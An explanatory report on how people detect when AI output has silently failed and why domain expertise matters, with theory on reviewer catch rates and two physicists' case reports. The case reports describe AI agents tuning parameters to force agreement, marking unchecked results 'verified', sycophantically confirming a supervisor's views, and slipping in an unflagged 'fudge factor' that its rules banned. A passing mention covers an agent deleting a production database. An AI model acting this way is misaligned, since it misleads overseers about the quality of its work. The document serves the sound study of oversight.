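# How People Notice That an AI Has Reached Its Limit, and Why It Can Take Domain Expertise to Step In

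## What it means for a model to reach its limit, and what the human partner has to do

People who use AI systems at work usually stay responsible for the result, so they have to decide whether an output is good enough and step in when it isn't. Researchers call this human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or what results from it. That person intervenes whenever they stop, correct, redirect or overrule the AI. They need to intervene when the model reaches its limit, the point in a task after which it no longer reliably produces correct work. The output may look the same after that point.

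Suppose a hospital manager gives an AI system ten years of discharge records and asks whether a certain infection is becoming more common. The system cleans the data, fits a trend and draws charts that show cases rising sharply in the sixth year and staying high. The code runs without errors, the axes are labeled, and the written summary matches the charts. But the analysis assumes that the diagnosis code for the infection meant the same thing in all ten years. In the sixth year, the hospital adopted a new coding system that merged several older categories into this one, which accounts for some or all of the rise. A clinical coder (the person who turns doctors' notes into those codes) would quickly think of this, while the manager could study the charts for hours without seeing a problem.

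### Visible and silent failures

If the system had failed to open the file, or had drawn a chart with no data in it, the manager would have known at once. Any attentive user can see a visible failure like this, or like an error message, a loop or a skipped step. The mistake about the codes is a silent failure, meaning wrong output that looks finished and plausible and carries no warning. An AI that builds data displays can fail silently by misreading the question or choosing a method that doesn't suit the data. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026) warns that the display "may appear correct even when the underlying analysis is flawed".

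A single job can include both an error that anyone can see and one that is harder to notice. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which an AI coding system tried to read a script at the wrong location, and the read failed. Anyone watching could have seen that. Later the system reported that a piece of setup was missing, although source code from the same session contained it. To doubt that report, a person would have had to know the code or go back and check.

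A visible failure can also turn into a silent one. When an internal error message slips into the text a language model is working from, the model may write something coherent but false around it instead of stopping. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on incidents in a system in continuous use, calls this "fail-plausible". Its cases include invented software releases and invented repair instructions for the computer the system ran on.

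*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible when "the user gave no overt indication that there was a problem". This definition depends on the user's behaviour, whereas silence in the sense above depends on the output. If someone spots a wrong answer and closes the window without comment, the failure is invisible but not silent. Two of the paper's types of invisible failure are also silent: the "confidence trap", where the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI gave with complete confidence, and the "silent mismatch", where a plausible response serves a different goal from the one the user had in mind.

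People can notice some silent failures without specialist knowledge. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, sorted flaws in AI analyses of marketing data by the knowledge a reader would need to see them. When asked how sales would respond to prices between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, which anyone can catch by rereading the question. When asked why sales peaked on certain dates, it left out holidays, and noticing that takes marketing knowledge. When asked what drives growth over several weeks, it compared sales with conditions at the time and ignored conditions in earlier weeks, and noticing that takes some statistics. None of these flaws produces an error message, and careful reading alone is mostly not enough to catch the last two.

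*DataSage* (2025) describes a real case much like the hospital example. An AI data analyst drew a misleading conclusion from a drop in business figures because it failed to connect the drop with the Chinese Spring Festival, a holiday that disrupts commerce.

### The four steps of an intervention

When an AI reaches its limit, a sign has to appear, and the person has to notice it, work out what is wrong, and act. The first three steps correspond to the conditions for successful monitoring that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which are that the information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. They treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the person looks for cues among a great deal that is harmless and gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. The person can miss an error or reject a correct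 output, so researchers need two numbers. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person identifies as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly rejects.

A user needs little more than attention to notice a visible failure, though tiredness, boredom and a cluttered screen can all reduce it. Finding the cause may take technical knowledge, but the user can stop the system and ask for help without knowing the cause.

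When a failure is silent, the person needs subject knowledge much earlier. The manager could see the jump in the sixth year on the screen, as the clinical coder would have, but only the coder had a reason to treat it as a sign of a problem. Often there is no sign until the person creates one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming task in which an AI writes code to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge reveals the fault. Entering a charge with an equal refund exposes it immediately, because the balance should then be zero. To find the fault without reading the code line by line, a person has to think of what might go wrong, produce evidence that could show it, and read that evidence correctly.

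Someone who understands the requirements and is willing to experiment can settle that task. The hospital case is harder because the records contain no note that the codes changed. Someone who knows how the records came about has to supply that fact. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on people and AI working together in data science, describes this kind of human contribution as "diagnosing flaws in a model's framing before they appear in the data".

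Stopping a system takes a working control and permission to use it, while correcting its work takes knowledge of what the right answer would look like. Sterz and colleagues call these "causal power" and "epistemic access", and count both as necessary for effective oversight, along with self-control and the right intentions. The manager in the example has the power to withdraw the analysis but doesn't know that it needs withdrawing. The clinical coder, who might see the charts in a newsletter a month later, could recognize the problem but has no power to withdraw the analysis. Even for someone with both, the repair can take a lot of work. *Agentic Dashboards* points out that an undo function is little help if the expert has to rebuild the entire analysis afterwards.

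### Expertise, reliance and warnings

Domain expertise is working knowledge of a task's subject, as distinct from skill in using AI or writing code. It depends on the task, so a job title is a poor guide to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust, who is a beginner at Rust. Its other example is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and who catches the case it mishandles at the end of the month. That accountant is an expert at the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are typically either domain experts or people trained to detect AI failures.

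Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these terms to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That definition is common, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), though not settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but isn't relying on it appropriately, because they aren't judging its advice. Rejecting more of a model's output helps only if the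 person is right more often than the model in the cases where they disagree.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's answer replace one's own search for evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition in which the machine's answer serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. A manager who glances at the charts and forwards them shows automation bias. A manager who checks every total by hand and reads the summary twice before forwarding the charts has searched for evidence, but has still accepted a wrong answer because they didn't know one fact about diagnosis codes. A prompt to slow down might help the first manager but would do very little for the second.

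The system itself might supply what the person lacks by showing an uncertainty signal, which is anything that indicates to the user that an output may be wrong, such as a percentage, a hedge in words or highlighted text. In the hospital example, the system failed without warning. The note "this assumes the codes did not change" would have given the manager something to ask about. A signal is useful only if it tends to appear when the output is wrong and not when the output is right.

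### From single answers to agents

Much of the vocabulary above comes from research on systems that gave one output at a time, a prediction or a risk score, which a person accepted or rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how the reviewer's job has grown since then. Chatbots produced long passages of text or code to review, often with no single correct answer to check them against, and agents then added actions to the material under review.

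An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or browser, with little or no human input between steps. Definitions differ somewhat. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the pursuit of user-specified goals in its definition, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much work the system does between points of human involvement.

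As that interval grows, the overseer has more to read. Anthropic found that from October 2025 to April 2026, each user instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Besides the final summary, an overseer might need to see the plans, commands, choice of tools and intermediate results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this material arrives faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that proper oversight would require assessing every decision point as an expert in the task would.

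Users also have fewer natural places to check an agent's work. A chatbot's answer does nothing until the user acts on it, which gives the user an obvious moment to stop and think. An agent continues without that pause. Designers can restore it by requiring approval for each action, but Anthropic notes that this becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Later work also builds on early mistakes. If the agent in the hospital goes on to forecast next year's infections and draft an order for supplies, the false rise affects both, and a person who questions the order has to trace the error back several steps.

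The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor gave the machine instructions and watched it carry them out. A coding agent works out much of how to do a task for itself. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) revised Sheridan's scheme based on observations of experienced developers at work. Its seven stages are plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). Waiting and reviewing are now separate stages, so much of the supervision can happen after the agent has done the work.

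By then it may be too late. Wang and colleagues separate failures that nobody notices in time from failures that people can see but cannot stop. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report with fabricated academic references to an Australian government department, and the failure stayed silent until an academic outside the firm identified the references after publication. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. People can recognise a missing database without domain expertise, but nine seconds was too little time for the fourth step.

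### Three questions and the evidence on them

No single method answers all three questions: whether people can tell when an AI is failing, whether domain expertise helps them and by how much, and whether the system can warn them itself.

Theory can establish when a reviewer's corrections would improve the result, given assumptions about what the reviewer and the model each know. Finding out whether real reviewers meet those assumptions requires observation. Case reports show in detail what a specialist caught and how, but they cover only what somebody found and chose to write up. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that the counts in their collection of 695 incidents describe the public record, not how often failures occur.

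Usage logs cover ordinary work on a larger scale than any laboratory study can. They are weaker evidence of whether users notice failures, because a silent failure that the user missed can look like a success in the log. Anthropic cannot see what happened to the work after a session ended, and it relies on a model to judge both the user's expertise and the outcome from each transcript.

In an experiment, researchers often plant the error themselves, so they know the right answer and can calculate how often people catch it, but this makes the task artificial. Dissanayake and colleagues used short programming tasks and acknowledge that their aggregate findings are specific to the defects they chose. Tests of a model's own signals compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. They usually involve no user, so they can't show whether anyone would heed the warning. Experiments on interfaces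 show people the warning and record what they do, though a single session can't show whether they would still look at it after seeing it several hundred times. Laws and company policies are evidence of what institutions expect from an overseer, but Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks barely address whether a person could realistically meet those expectations.

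## Theory: when a reviewer's knowledge improves the result

A reviewer who overrules an AI can make the result worse. Whether the corrections outweigh the damage depends on the model's accuracy (a), the reviewer's catch rate (h) and the reviewer's false-alarm rate (f).

### The break-even point

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so overruling the model turns a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong. The model is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, and the reviewer catches a share h of those, which adds (1 − a)h to the accuracy. The model is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of those, which takes away af. The change in accuracy is therefore

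(1 − a)h − af

and review helps only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a). That second fraction is the number of right answers the model gives for every wrong one, which is 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%.

As an invented example, suppose a novice catches 40% of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct answers, while an expert catches 80% and wrongly rejects 5%. Applying these rates to 10,000 answers illustrates the calculation.

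| Model's accuracy | Reviewer | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Novice | 400 | 900 | 85% |
| 90% | Expert | 800 | 450 | 93.5% |
| 99% | Novice | 40 | 990 | 89.5% |
| 99% | Expert | 80 | 495 | 94.85% |

With the same skill, the expert who improves the 90% model's results makes the 99% model's results considerably worse, because there are now only 100 errors to find and 9,900 correct answers to spoil. A reviewer needs a higher h/f to improve on a more accurate model. The novice, with an h/f of 4, helps only while the model is less than 80% accurate, and the expert, with an h/f of 16, helps up to about 94%. To help at 99% while still catching 80% of errors, the expert would have to reject fewer than about one in 120 correct answers.

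Published results fit this pattern at least roughly. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of decision systems, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever did better alone. Combining them improved results where the AI did not outperform the humans.

Subject knowledge affects both h and f. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related formula that also includes the reviewer's own accuracy. (Its labels are reversed from the ones here, with "hit" meaning following correct advice and "false alarm" meaning following incorrect advice.) In its model, reviewers reconsider only when their own answer differs from the AI's. They catch an error by sticking to a right answer of their own, and spoil a correct output by sticking to a wrong one. To catch 80% of an AI's errors in this model,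 a reviewer must be able to answer, unaided, at least 80% of the questions the AI got wrong.

### Doubting without overruling

The expert in the table doesn't have to act on every doubt. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs, from their readiness to report an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. A reviewer who decides to be more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more correct work, because only their readiness has changed.

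A reviewer can sometimes do better by overruling the model less readily. If the expert's suspicions follow the bell curves that the theory usually assumes, and the model is 99% accurate, the expert does best to overrule it only when nearly certain. The expert would then catch about 27% of the errors and reject about 0.1% of the correct answers, which would raise accuracy slightly, to 99.2%. The novice gains much less from such restraint. Even with the best threshold, the novice could raise a 90% model only to about 90.2%. But either reviewer has to know how accurate the model is to choose the right threshold.

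The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If letting an error through is k times as bad as making a correct answer wrong, the threshold for h/f is divided by k. The expert who overrules freely at 99% accuracy does more good than harm once k exceeds about 6, which is easy to imagine when the error is a missed cancer.

The assumption that overruling always turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right doesn't hold for open-ended work. An editor who rejects a correct paragraph may write another correct one, which does no harm. An engineer may spot a real fault but repair it badly. If the expert in the table fixed only half of the errors they caught, review would make the 90% model's results slightly worse, correcting 400 wrong answers but spoiling 450 right ones.

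The largest omission is the reviewer's option to ask for a second look. A false alarm then takes extra time instead of lowering accuracy. If the model were 99% accurate, the expert would flag 575 of the 10,000 answers, including 80 wrong ones. A second look that always reached the truth would raise accuracy to 99.8%. A fallible second look would still help. If a second expert with the same rates judged independently, and the two overruled the model only when both objected, they would catch 64% of the errors and wrongly overrule 0.25% of the correct answers, raising accuracy to 99.4%.

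Real judgments are not that independent. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. They simulated the procedure using existing judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and news headlines. It beat AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. People who saw AI advice that was correct but contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. On those averages, keeping their own answer avoided an error in about 10 of every hundred cases and caused one in about 14. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected an incorrect AI only 47% of the time, because people and AI tended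 to go wrong on the same cases. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, there is no tie, so the second person doesn't review the case.

Another option is to send people only the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a scheme that accepts the AI's rating when its confidence is above a threshold and asks humans to rate the rest. This changes a, the AI's accuracy on the cases reviewers see. If the model is right on only 70% of the cases it passes on, even the novice from the table raises accuracy on them to 75%. Reviewers don't see the errors the AI makes with high confidence, so the scheme depends on how well the confidence score separates right ratings from wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points.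 To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%.

### Why users misjudge where the limit lies

A reviewer deciding how hard to look needs to know how accurate the model is on the task at hand, and that accuracy can change sharply between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as an information problem. In the model, an AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are small near a known point and large in the middle of a wide gap. Users know the AI's average quality but can't see where the gaps are.

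Users whose work is spread evenly over the possible tasks meet a model's weak spots more often than a count of those spots would suggest, because the larger gaps cover more tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A user who knows where the model is reliable can keep to those tasks, and so gets value even from a system that would be too risky to use without that knowledge. Learning this from experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once. Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that organisations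 can weight the figures by the work they do.

Without such a map, people generalise from what they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second estimate matched the first. When people did change their estimates, they did so predictably, much as they might when judging another person's expertise. Some who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

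Vafa and colleagues used these data to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched best when a missed opportunity and a mistake counted equally. It matched worst when the user would rely on a model only if 99% sure of it, which suggests that a more capable model can lead to more misplaced confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4's score was close to the best of the eight (0.379 against 0.392) and the beliefs came from a program trained on the survey rather than from people choosing what to delegate. All eight models are also long out of date, though the way people infer what a model can do is a habit of the users rather than a property of those models.

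Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that the habit arises because people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lowered their opinion of it more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

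In a further experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but many participants had not learned where the AI was weak even after 60 rounds of feedback. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not.

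A later experiment complicates this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, but they did so by only about a cent, and the difference was not significant. They suggest that the effect depends on how clearly users can see the pattern of failure, and in this experiment the pattern was about equally clear in both conditions. The experiment measured how much people would pay to use the tool,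 so it leaves open whether they could predict its next mistake.

None of these experiments was designed to test specialists on their own work. Specialists know best which parts of their field people find hard, but if the AI tends to fail on other parts, they may check the wrong ones. An accountant might check a difficult consolidation carefully and skim the currency conversion, even if the AI is more likely to get the conversion wrong. Expertise helps people catch errors in the outputs they examine, but it helps them less in choosing which outputs to examine.

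### Monitoring a system that rarely fails

The break-even formula treats the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewer. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to think that the catch rate falls as the machine improves. Designers of process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge observed, automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including watching for the automation to fail. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

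Operators can also lose their skill after months of monitoring, and they are likely to have to take over just when something unusual is wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. So as a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer needs more skill to improve its results but gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and suggested a period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Since simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, the training would have to teach general strategies.

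Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control, and urged that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Silent failures in AI output violate this principle. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited these arguments three decades later, using case studies from three fields, and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

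Only some of this applies to reviewing documents. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while someone reviewing a report can put it down and come back to it, so the half-hour limit applies more directly to watching an agent run than to reading what it produced. The argument about lost skill doesn't depend on speed. Neither does Bainbridge's point that an operator has "an impossible task" in checking a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator has no better standard to check it by, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

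### When checking is easier than producing

In Berger and colleagues' model, people catch only the errors they could have avoided themselves. That limit holds only if checking a decision takes the same ability as making it, and often it doesn't. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be beyond a computer, but checking the answer by multiplying them takes a moment. In work like that, a reviewer can catch nearly every error and raise almost no false alarms without being able to do the job.

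Mathematics now has the most developed example. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof took about 100 mathematicians and runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. No human could review that much, but no one needs to review the logic because the computer checks it. When it rejects a step, the agents can try again, and only computing time is lost.

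The checker also found problems in the published arguments that expert readers had not corrected. Most were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial was in the published proof of a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they proved the theorem a different way.

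The expert still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would accept no proof of it, because it is false. If a statement is true but weaker than the intended one, Lean can accept a proof of it, so the mistake is easier to miss. Among 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily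 assume so.

Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. *Formal Papers* is Google DeepMind's collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean has checked the proofs, but Google DeepMind similarly says that people still need to verify that the statements are faithful to the originals. Checking statements takes expertise, but it is much less work than reading 15,000 pages.

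Checkers this strong exist where people can state what counts as correct in a form a machine can test. Much of pure mathematics now qualifies, and the range is growing. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* adds a reference work of some 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, whose definitions later proofs can reuse. Programs with a complete formal specification also qualify, as do puzzles and timetables with fixed rules.

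Most software has only a partial checker. A compiler rejects malformed code, and tests catch the faults somebody thought to test for. In one research project, however, a tuned constant passed every test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Bookkeeping also has only a partial checker. Software can confirm that the totals agree, but not that the AI put a payment in the right category.

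Diagnosis, legal advice, policy analysis and most data analysis have no checker for the part that matters most. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. In the hospital example, a program could prove that the trend line follows from the discharge records, but not that the codes in those records had kept their meaning.

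## Case reports: specialists supervising AI through research projects

Two physicists who supervised AI systems through research projects, one in December 2025 and the other in April 2026, published detailed accounts of what went wrong and how they found out. Both knew their subjects thoroughly, but in each project the worst mistake went uncorrected for days.

### A physics paper written by prompt

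In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, set out to produce a research paper without doing any of the calculations. The rules, which Schwartz described on Anthropic's website the following March, allowed only text prompts to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5. Schwartz could not edit files or supply calculations, but could pass on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0.

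The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Theory predicts how often each value occurs, but the usual approximations break down at one point in that distribution, and the paper was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a typical project for a second-year graduate student, with an established method and a clear goal, and was confident of completing it without help. When Schwartz put the whole task into a single prompt, every leading model failed. The three models then drafted a plan together, with 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude worked through it one task at a time.

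Some of the early failures could be noticed without knowing any physics. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Later it tried to merge two tasks into one. When Schwartz told it to compare the draft with its own notes, file by file, it often found formulas that didn't match.

By the third day Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. It had also written "verified" about results it hadn't checked. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler standard expansion, it produced documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. In the code, it replaced one formula with a simplified product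 of two factors. This gave the expected answer when one of the factors was 1, but any product would have done so, so the agreement didn't show that the simplified formula was correct.

GPT-5 has shown the same habit as Claude. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes a 2025 project in which an expert used GPT-5 to model how fusion fuel burns. The expert had to reject coarse approximations that GPT-5 had silently substituted for full calculations, and to recognise when its output was still noise.

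The uncertainty band in Schwartz's paper was harder to judge. Physicists estimate such a band by varying a calculation in standard ways and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz had asked for variations in three parts of the calculation: the initial hard collision, the jets of particles it produces, and the low-energy radiation. Claude drew a smooth band that looked right, but it had dropped the hard-collision variation as too large and then adjusted the curve to look smoother. The plot gave little sign of this, because the correct version in the finished paper looks similar. A programmer with no physics training might have noticed that the code contained only two of the three variations, but it took a physicist to know whether there was a good reason to drop the third.

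The most serious error came near the start of the paper, in the central formula, which splits the prediction into factors that physicists can calculate separately. All the later results depend on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. Claude did not find it either, although Schwartz had repeatedly asked it to look for mistakes. Confirming the error took hours. Correcting it then took one prompt, in which Schwartz told Claude that its treatment of particles travelling in nearly the same direction was wrong and that it must derive the factor for the jets from first principles. Claude repaired the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

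Berger and colleagues' model implies that Schwartz should have caught this error, since Schwartz could have derived the formula. But the model doesn't account for the time a derivation takes, and a supervisor has little reason to spend hours checking a formula that looks natural.

Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to run. These were standard in the field, such as testing whether the answer stays the same when an arbitrary reference scale changes, and each one exposed more bugs. Once Schwartz had told it what to do, Claude took about five minutes per check, while a student who didn't know how to do them might take two weeks on each.

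Checking one model's work with another helped a good deal. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, then gave the details to GPT and Gemini. Claude and GPT caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities from this kind of calculation or account for a leftover log(4π), perhaps because the models had learned from much the same textbooks.

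Claude tended to stop looking for errors after finding one, so Schwartz learned to keep asking until it found no new ones. But under enough pressure, Claude gave whatever answer Schwartz seemed to want, whether or not it was justified, so it could have confirmed a supervisor's wrong hunch.

The paper took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that working alone would have taken three to five months, and working with a student one to two years. These estimates come from one person, who had picked the problem as suitable, but they suggest that even someone who has to check every step can save a lot of time.

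### Thirty-three sessions inside the wrong design

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days as it built a new program to predict how galaxies cluster. Unlike Schwartz, Nguyen could test every function against known results, because an established program already did the same calculation. The agent began each session with no memory of earlier ones and used a shared log to see what it had already tried.

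Nguyen logged 15 issues over 57 sessions and credits the agent with solving 10 of them alone, including a wrong unit and an incomplete table of numbers. When a test showed a discrepancy, the agent compared intermediate results with those of the established program until it found the cause. Nguyen helped solve two more issues faster by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size, which the agent had missed because the curves had the right shape. The remaining three needed a physicist's judgment and took up most of the project.

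Sound waves in the early universe left a slightly preferred distance between galaxies, and the later motion of matter has blurred it. Astronomers infer the distance to a galaxy from its redshift, which also depends on how fast the galaxy is moving toward or away from us. The blurring in their maps is therefore stronger along the line of sight than across it. The agent had built its program around tables that are correct only if the blurring is the same in every direction.

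After the first 24 sessions, the three outputs that don't depend on direction were accurate to within 1%, but the six that do were off by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding terms and comparing the tables with the established program. Each repair improved one output and made another worse, because no choice of coefficients could make all six correct.

Anyone reading the test results could have seen that the work was stuck. Nguyen told the agent that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and that it should reconsider the design instead of tuning it, but the agent reaffirmed the design and went back to the coefficients. It changed course when Nguyen supplied the relevant physics, explaining that the blurring depends on direction, and proposed calculating the clustering at a set of angles, then combining the results. The agent carried out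 the redesign in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%, with four of the six outputs better than 1%.

Rescuing the project may not have required a physicist. When the agent first surveyed the established program, it found two versions of the calculation, a simpler one that it copied and a more complex one that allowed for direction. Nguyen never tried telling it to look at the more complex version without explaining why, but acknowledges that some such hint might have worked. Someone who knew no cosmology but had read the agent's notes could have given that hint.

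Two of the nine outputs still failed by 1–2%. The agent added an adjustable number to one of the formulas, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought every output within 1%. It saved the change with all tests passing. Nguyen's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent presented the number as a free parameter in an existing formula and didn't flag it as a violation.

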